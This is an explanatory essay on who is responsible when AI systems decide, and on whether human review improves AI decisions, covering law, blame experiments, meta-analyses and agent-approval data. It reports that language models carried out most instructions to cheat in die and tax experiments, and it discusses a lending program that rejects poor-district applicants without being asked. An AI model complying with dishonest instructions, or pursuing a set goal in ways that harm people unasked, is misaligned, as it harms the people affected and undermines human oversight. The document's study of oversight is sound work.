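The manager deserves blame only if the bank could reasonably have expected her to do better. With sixty files in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she had time to find the letter and is at fault for not looking. If it takes twenty, she could check only 24 files a day, and most of the blame belongs to whoever set her workload.

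Legal liability determines who has to pay or put things right, and it can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy. In the EU, the nurse would normally claim against the bank, not the manager. She would have more trouble claiming against the program's maker. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from December 2026, treat software as a product, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a more expensive loan.

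The manager may feel terrible when she hears about the letter, or she may feel nothing because she thinks the program refused the loan. Her feelings don't determine whether she was to blame, but they may affect how she handles the next file.

### The responsibility gap

With some machines, nobody may be to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues for this in roughly five steps:

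1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. Control means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has control. The operator answers for what it does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for defects.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules by which it acts, so its manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do.
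4. The operator often cannot supervise it either, because it has more information than she does or works too fast.
5. Some of its actions are therefore beyond anyone's control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The makers may be able to prove that the average waiting time will eventually be as short as possible, but a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors along the way. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it has to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

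The third step applies best to systems that keep learning after they are sold. If the developers trained the lending program once and then left it unchanged, the bank can test it on thousands of old applications before using it.

A more general reply is that designers and deployers remain answerable even for errors they could not foresee individually. Matthias argues in a footnote that statistical knowledge is not enough, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work well does not rule out an error. But people can be responsible for a risk without knowing which cases will go wrong. A restaurant that serves undercooked chicken to a thousand customers is to blame even though it cannot predict which of them will fall ill. A bank that knows its program gets 15 cases in 100 wrong still chose to use it, set the managers' workload and decided whether to offer an appeal.

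The reply doesn't close the gap completely. Suppose the bank tested the program carefully, gave its managers enough time and offered an appeal, but the nurse was still wrongly refused. The bank is responsible for using the program, but perhaps nobody is to blame for the mistake. She could still get her €900 back if the law made the bank pay for errors that were nobody's fault. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

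He also considers having a human expert verify every output and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for a cancer-detection system meant for rural areas without a pathologist, and adds that nobody would need the machines if each one could have an expert to control it. Many organisations have since assigned people to oversee machines anyway, and those people can be blamed when something goes wrong.

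### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. The human absorbs the blame and protects the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. John Naughton's *This morning's Observer column* lists three examples: the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France jet and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

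Matthias's fear that nobody would be responsible and Elish's fear that the wrong person will be blamed could both come true in the same accident. If nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, but people still want someone to blame, the nearest operator is the obvious choice.

The Uber case shows how hard it can be to tell whether blame is misplaced. In March 2018 the self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly, overseeing its drivers badly and doing too little about automation complacency. The driver was at fault, and Uber had given her a job that researchers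 had long known people do badly. A person who is partly to blame can still be a moral crumple zone if she takes more of the blame than her share of the control justifies.

Elish chose high-profile accidents, so her cases show that this happens, but not how often. The lending manager is in a similar position, though. According to University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, the phrase "human in the loop" implies that human judgement can always overrule the machine. If the bank assures its customers of this but gives the manager too little time to check the program's refusals, her signature makes them look like her own judgement, and she gets the blame for decisions over which she had only formal authority.

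### Where the blame goes

Economists have measured blame with games in which players can give up points to punish each other. In the main experiment of *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), groups of four shared 20 points. One player, the decider, could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and a second player 9 each and leave 1 each for the other two. He could also delegate the choice to the second player. One of the remaining two players could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others. In another version, the decider could delegate the choice to a die.

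| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the decider | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| Decider chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Decider delegated, second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Decider chose it (version with a die) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Decider delegated, die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person moved most of the punishment to that person. The deciders seem to have expected this, because 56 per cent delegated when the others could punish them, but only 17 per cent did when punishment was impossible. Delegating also earned deciders more points, 5.93 on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

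A die has no intentions, so it is the nearest thing in the experiment to a simple machine. The decider avoided less punishment by using the die than by using a person. But with the die, the punishment the decider avoided did not shift to the second player. Together the two players lost only 3.7 points when the die chose the unfair split, compared with about 5 when either of them chose it. This drop in total punishment is roughly what one would expect from Matthias's argument when a machine makes the choice.

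In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 participants solve logic puzzles, then choose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a third person's pay. The delegate was either another participant or a program that made errors about as often as the participants did. The third person could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to €4.

After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the program received 44 cents more than people who had relied on their own work (p = 0.041). With a human delegate, the difference was only 10 cents and not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment. However, they didn't test whether 44 cents differs significantly from 10, and their figures imply a p-value of about 0.2 for that comparison. People who delegated to the program also received more after a right answer, by 32 cents,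 though this could easily be chance. The third person may have approved of using the program, whatever the result.

Other studies have found different results. Feier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt about as responsible and guilty when they shared a decision with a machine as when they shared it with a person. Hüholt and Szech cite another in *Trusting machines with morality* (2026), in which people rewarded others less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a human. So it is unclear whether delegating to an algorithm takes more or less blame off a person than delegating to another human.

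By signing and sending the refusal, the lending manager may attract blame without sparing the bank any. Feier and colleagues mention an experiment in which people could shift blame even to an effectively powerless delegate. But *Shifting blame?*, by Garofalo and Rott, reports an experiment in which some decision-makers had a spokesperson announce their unfair decisions. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision-maker more heavily.

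### Letting the machine do the cheating

People who expect less blame may also behave worse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people roll a die ten times in private and paid them one cent for each point reported. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported their own rolls. Others had to let a machine report them, and instructed it by writing a rule for each number, picking a set of examples to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

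| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following the participant's rules | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal the participant set | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost the same way. A person who cheats with rules has to write down the lie, such as "if I roll a 2, report a 6". With the dial, she only has to ask for more profit and can leave the machine to work out how.

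The drop to 15 per cent partly reflects how the researchers counted. Only one of the dial's seven settings was honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven. But Köbis and colleagues report that their main findings held when they compared the reported die rolls instead, so the counting doesn't explain the whole effect.

The vagueness of the instruction may matter more than whether a machine or a person receives it. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that they asked for more from a machine than from a person. In a later experiment on tax, participants wanted a machine to declare 83 per cent of their income and a person to declare 85 per cent.

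The delegates differed much more in how readily they obeyed. Köbis and colleagues report that people carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60 per cent of these instructions in the tax experiment and 95 per cent in the die experiment. Newer models have replaced these four and may behave differently.

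A bank that wants its managers to reject all loan applicants from a poor district has to tell them so, and some managers may refuse. If the bank instead tells a program to minimise defaults, the program may reject the same applicants without anyone asking for this. The executive who set the goal can then say, perhaps truthfully, that she didn't know. Matthias would count her ignorance as a lack of control, but it resulted from the instruction she chose to give.

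### Whether people feel less responsible

Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions in all four of their studies but found no clear pattern in the answers, so the answers don't establish that participants cheated more because they felt less responsible.

Psychologists study a related feeling, the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. They can measure it indirectly, because when people deliberately cause something, the delay between the action and its effect tends to seem shorter than it is. Berberian and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure with people supervising a simulated aircraft. As automation took over more of the task, the illusion weakened, which suggests that people felt less in control of what happened. But people can still feel responsible for a result even when they feel little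 control over it.

Hüholt and Szech asked about responsibility directly. Their 5,639 participants could decide whether a charity would get $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin supplements for seven children, or they could delegate the decision. In the first study, 17 per cent delegated when the delegate was an AI and 7 per cent when it was another participant. In the second, 28 per cent delegated when it was an AI and 18 per cent when it was another participant.

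In the second study, people who delegated the decision rated their responsibility about three-quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale than people who decided for themselves. This gap was 0.24 points wider when the available delegate was an AI rather than a human. Most of that extra gap came from people who kept the decision, who felt slightly more responsible if they could have delegated to an AI than if they could have delegated to a human. Among people who delegated, ratings differed by only about 0.08 points between AI and human delegates. People who felt less responsible to begin with may also have been more willing to delegate, so the ratings don't establish that delegating made people feel less responsible.

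The reasons people gave in the first study don't suggest that they chose the AI to escape responsibility. The published percentages imply that 13 people delegated to the AI to hand over responsibility, and 12 delegated to a human for the same reason. But 30 people chose the AI because they thought it would decide better, and only one person chose the human for that reason. Hüholt and Szech suspect that some of this confidence in the AI was an excuse, because people who could delegate to an AI rated its abilities slightly higher when the donation was real than when it was imaginary.

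In the loan experiment on AI-induced responsibility, by contrast, people took more responsibility for a bad outcome after working with an AI than after working with a colleague. They worked alongside the AI, whereas participants in Hüholt and Szech's study gave the decision away. A manager who still signs every file may therefore feel quite responsible, even if the program has real authority.

### What European law requires

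Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls "automation bias". Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

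These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. Being aware of automation bias may not prevent it. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered the scores even of doctors trained to judge an AI's output.

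Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. Even then, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

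The nurse's rights therefore depend on whether the manager's signature counts as human involvement. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, it counts only if the manager has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So if the manager signs whatever the program proposes, the nurse probably keeps her rights under Article 22. But she would have to show that nobody had really read her file, and the bank would have a record of a manager approving the refusal.

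### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that, by assuming people can provide it, the policies legitimise the use of faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the last word, and can blame that official if something goes wrong. On this view, a legal duty of oversight can create moral crumple zones.

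Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Green writes about governments, but the same test would be hard for the bank to meet, because it would have to show that managers with eight minutes per file catch enough of the program's errors.

The best argument for keeping a named human responsible is that it gives people someone to complain to. If the refusal carries the manager's name, the nurse can call the manager, ask for the reason and point out the letter in her own file. If the manager has the power to reverse the refusal, she can do so the same day. This is valuable even if the manager never catches an error unprompted, because the nurse knows something about the case that the manager and the program both missed.

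But this argument supports having a person hear complaints, not having one sign every refusal beforehand. The bank could let the program send out refusals labelled as its own and give the manager enough time to deal properly with applicants who object. Some applicants wouldn't realise they had grounds to object, so the bank would also have to explain each refusal.

A token signature can make a refusal harder to contest. The GDPR gives people a right to demand human intervention and a specific right to information about the logic behind a decision, but both cover only decisions based solely on automated processing. The bank could try to deny the nurse both rights by claiming that its manager made the decision.

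## Does human review improve what the AI decides?

Laws that require human oversight are based on the assumption that people who can change an AI's decisions will usually improve them. To test this, researchers need to know how well the AI does alone, and most experiments don't measure that. They compare people who have an AI with people who don't. From such a comparison, the bank could learn whether its lending managers make better decisions with the program, but not whether they improve the program's decisions.

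### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

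People with an AI did considerably better than people without one (*g* = 0.64). But on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). This is a strict comparison, since an organisation may not know beforehand which is better. When the two are about equally good, chance decides which one scores higher and is used for the comparison, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is.

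The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so this loss is a fair estimate of how much human review worsens decisions when the AI is better than the reviewer.

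Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation, which assumes that people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, supports this. On that assumption, exactly one of the two would have been right on 48 per cent of the hotel reviews. To reach 69 per cent accuracy overall, people must have sided with the right one in about 60 per cent of those cases. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69 per cent of them. On the bird task, people must have sided with the right one about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 61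 per cent if they had always trusted themselves.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few involved anything like a current chatbot. About 85 per cent of the results came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, and there the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 results this difference could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore thought generative AI, which produces such content, was a promising place to look for combinations that outperform either alone.

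On average, newer studies have not supported this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers, all on experiments with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This analysis shares almost no studies with the earlier one, so it is close to an independent replication. The confidence intervals overlap, so the results don't show that combinations of people and AI are getting worse.

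AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included a measurement of how the AI performed alone. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, though experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

### Radiologists who moved towards the AI and gained nothing

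*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when an expert sees a good prediction, which an average over many experiments cannot show. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of each condition. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used.

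The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A statistical model that optimally combined its predictions with the radiologists' own readings would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history did bring their estimates 4 per cent closer to the correct diagnosis.

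Accuracy stayed the same because gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the AI's prediction was uncertain. They also made radiologists who were unsure more accurate, but made those who had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In simplified form, their model is

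new odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*

where *b* is 1 for someone who gives the AI full weight and less than 1 for someone who gives it too little. The strength of the evidence is how many times likelier the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if he doesn't.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by 4. But the prediction is partly based on the same shadow, so for someone who has already seen it, the prediction should multiply the odds by only 1.5, which gives a probability of 27 per cent. The radiologist overlooks this overlap and also gives the AI only half weight (*b* = 0.5). She multiplies the odds by the square root of 4, or 2, which gives 33 per cent. If she orders more tests whenever the probability is above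 30 per cent, the prediction leads her to order tests the evidence doesn't justify, even though she trusted the AI too little.

Giving the AI's prediction too little weight cannot do this by itself, because the radiologist still moves toward the right answer but stops short of it. Counting the same evidence twice can push her past the right answer, and telling her to trust the AI more would make that mistake worse in a case like this one.

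The radiologists' mistakes did not come from too little effort, which was the suspected cause in the recruiter experiment. The radiologists took about 4 per cent longer when they had the AI, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

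Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct diagnosis. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019. A radiologist would have less to add to a newer system that also read the patient's history.

### A stronger AI, the same result

If people combine their judgement with an AI's this badly, a better AI may not improve their work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested this at Yale with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating supplier contracts. Merali randomly gave them no AI or one of 13 language models, and experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. He also had the models do the analytical tasks alone.

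| Who did the analytical tasks | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

Every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised the grade of its own work by about half a point, but the grades of people who worked with the models showed no such trend. Merali concludes that people improved the work of weak models and made the work of strong ones worse, bringing it closer to their own level.

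The averages fit that description, but Merali did not compare individual drafts before and after people edited them. Participants chose what to ask the model in a chat window. Some may have asked for help with only part of the task, or left out material the model needed, and so never seen a draft worth 6 points. In that case, the loss came from how they used the model, not from how they reviewed its work. Few people used each model, so Merali could also have missed a modest upward trend.

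Participants had a financial reason to submit the better version, since a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay from $15 to $30. The strongest models' unedited answers would often have earned that grade, so participants who rewrote such an answer must not have seen that it was better than their own.

Better AI models saved time, about 8 per cent for each year of progress. This resembles the simplest case in Aouad and colleagues' model, in which a worker with a better AI does less work and her output stays the same. But their model doesn't explain why her output with the AI would be worse than the AI's own.

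### Approving what an agent does

A person who uses an AI agent can check each of its actions, check only the result, or watch and step in if needed. Software developers have the most experience with this. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code for the user. By default, it used to ask permission for each action, but users could also let it approve its own actions.

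Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. (A turn is a stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step, which is often called supervising by exception.

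The figures are also compatible with less oversight. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once she approves everything automatically, she can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if she steps in less often overall. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in only about a third of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17 per cent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the same data show that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

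Telling good supervision from neglect requires knowing whether people step in when the agent is wrong. Data on Anthropic's other customers give some cause for doubt. A person was involved in 87 per cent of the agents' simplest actions but only 67 per cent of the most complex ones. One would expect the opposite if people were saving their attention for the actions that most needed it. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, which explains the pattern but does not make it less of a concern.

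Asking people to approve every action may not be real oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This is weak evidence on its own, because most of the actions are harmless. So the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

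An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the check had let through, so using both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing the requests with its automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and people may guard their own files more carefully. But research on complacency would lead us to expect the decline over a session, and the low stakes alone don't easily explain it, since they were the same throughout.

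Users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent presents for a whole task, but only 3 per cent of its single actions. Plans come up less often and take longer to read, and the user knows what she wants, which the agent may not. A developer who reads the plan carefully and then lets the agent work may be overseeing it better than one who clicks "approve" on a hundred single actions.

### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

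Even a conscientious reviewer can run out of time. Programmers usually submit each set of changes as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the changes become part of the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for each engineer to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests. Ten months later, the company had nearly reached the target, and AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had roughly tripled since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

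| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have given about as much close attention as before but spread it over more code. That points to a shortage of time rather than a loss of interest, and urging reviewers to take more responsibility would not fix it.

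The quality of the code did not visibly suffer, and the share of changes that engineers later had to undo fell slightly. If human review had been catching many serious errors, we would expect that share to rise as review declined. However, He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain. Better AI could also have offset the loss of review. The study covered one company that was unusually keen on AI, and others may have fared differently.

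Other evidence on how closely people read AI-written code is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. It also cites research showing that many AI-generated pull requests get no review, and that people who do get involved often steer the agent instead of judging the finished code independently.

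Programmers disagree about whether people should keep reviewing AI-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that regards human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people accountable at every step. The company StrongDM tells its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Its critics reply that humans "own the merge button", meaning that a person has to decide what goes into the product.

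Fewer approvals can therefore mean losing a check that was probably done badly, as when a developer stops approving single commands, or one whose value is unknown, as when a company stops reading a third of its code. In both cases, supervising by exception works only if something, increasingly another AI, alerts the person to the exception.

### Losing the skill to review

People may also catch fewer of an AI's errors the longer they review it. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, workers who try less because they have a better AI gradually lose skill. A reviewer needs some of that skill to notice when the AI is wrong.

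The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI to point out adenomas in late 2021. They compared examinations done *without* AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

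The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the kind of patients or the time of year. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out, and looked less carefully when it was off. That habit might disappear quickly once they stopped using the AI, whereas a lost skill would take practice to regain.

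A later Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

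| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors ended up about where they had started. For the experienced doctors, the data fit anything from a fall to about 23 per cent to a rise to about 31 per cent. That range allows for a moderate loss but just about excludes one as large as in Poland. This study wasn't randomised either. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more growths, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

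Training with AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures when they worked independently. But the study compared only six doctors, using existing records.

The argument is therefore weaker than it looks, because working with an AI can be practice if the person still examines the case. A doctor who uses AI still holds the camera and watches the screen, while a lending manager who signs files without reading them gets no such practice. None of these studies tested whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, which is what the argument is about.

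### When a person adds something

A reviewer can improve on an AI only if she would get right some of the cases it gets wrong. This can happen when she has information the AI lacks. The radiologists had the clinical history, and developers know what they want their program to do. The lending manager could have read the letter in the nurse's file, but she didn't open the file.

The manager can also improve decisions without private information if she makes different mistakes from the AI. Suppose the lending program gets 15 cases in 100 wrong. If she would be right in 12 of those 15 on her own, the pair could in principle reach 97 per cent accuracy. If she would be right in only 2, because the same files mislead them both, the pair could reach at most 87 per cent. Her own accuracy could be the same in both situations, so an employer can't tell how useful she is by testing her alone.

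All this only makes an improvement possible. To achieve it, she also has to be able to tell when the AI is wrong. The gain is still her justified overrides minus her unjustified ones. If the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and she corrects a share *h* of its errors but spoils a share *f* of its right answers, that comes to

*p* × *h* − (1 − *p*) × *f*

The manager from the first example corrected a third of the program's errors, but she also changed 18 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. With a program that is wrong in 15 cases out of 100, her review helps only if she changes fewer than about 6 per cent of the right answers. If the program were wrong in only 1 case out of 100 and she still corrected a third of its errors, that limit would fall to about one right answer in 300. A reviewer who is good enough for today's AI may therefore do harm with a better one, even if her own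 skill hasn't changed.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is reasonable for many loans but not for an agent that is about to delete a company's database. Wrongly stopping a harmless command may waste a few minutes. Suppose a dangerous command does 100 times as much damage as a needless stop, and one command in 100 is dangerous. Leaving aside the time she spends, a reviewer who catches a third of the dangerous commands does more good than harm if she stops less than about a third of the harmless ones. If she catches only 5 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, she has to stop less than about 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

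## Ways to keep people engaged without losing good advice

Most remedies for disengagement make people slower to accept an AI's advice, so they may catch more of its errors but also reject more good advice. Employers can change what they pay people for, what people must do before deciding, or which cases people see.

### A bonus for working it out oneself

In the model from *When Thinking Pays Off*, a rational person may follow an AI she knows is less accurate than she is, because it saves her effort. She earns γ for a right answer and loses β for a wrong one, and working out her own answer takes effort that she values at λ. If *P*(AI) and *P*(H) are the AI's and her own chances of being right, she accepts the AI's answer when

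*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ/(γ + β)

The proposed remedy is a bonus θ that she gets only if she works out the answer herself and gets it right. The condition then becomes

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) + (θ*P*(H) − λ)/(γ + β)

A bonus of λ/*P*(H) makes the last term zero, so she accepts the AI only when it is at least as accurate as she is.

Suppose the lending manager earns €6 for a right decision, loses €4 for a wrong one and values the effort of reading a file at €1. On this file she would be right 80 per cent of the time and the program 75 per cent. Her average payoff, after subtracting the effort, is:

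| | She accepts the program's answer | She reads the file and decides |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | €3.50 | €3.00 |
| Bonus of €1.25 | €3.50 | €4.00 |
| Bonus of €3 | €3.50 | €5.40 |

Without a bonus, she signs without reading the file. The €1.25 bonus gets her to read it, which prevents five errors in every 100 files but raises her average pay by €1.50 per file. The bank therefore gains only if an error costs it more than €30. With the €3 bonus, she would follow her own judgement unless the program was at least 94 per cent likely to be right, so the bank would have replaced over-reliance with under-reliance. The right bonus also varies from file to file with her effort and her chance of being right, and the bank cannot easily observe either.

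The researchers tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. The second earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. The third also earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus 6 more if they had solved the image themselves and the AI had low confidence.

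| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people openly accepted the AI's answer, but much of the drop came from people clicking "solve" and then entering the answer they had just seen. Some told the researchers that they did this for the money. The bonus paid on every image rewarded this most.

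The effect on accuracy is doubtful. The researchers report that the one-point differences are highly significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which with 60 people in each group would normally give a p-value of around 0.6. Their test seems to have treated its statistical weights as extra observations. The same problem affects their most encouraging result, that the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 50 to 57 per cent on images where people usually beat the AI.

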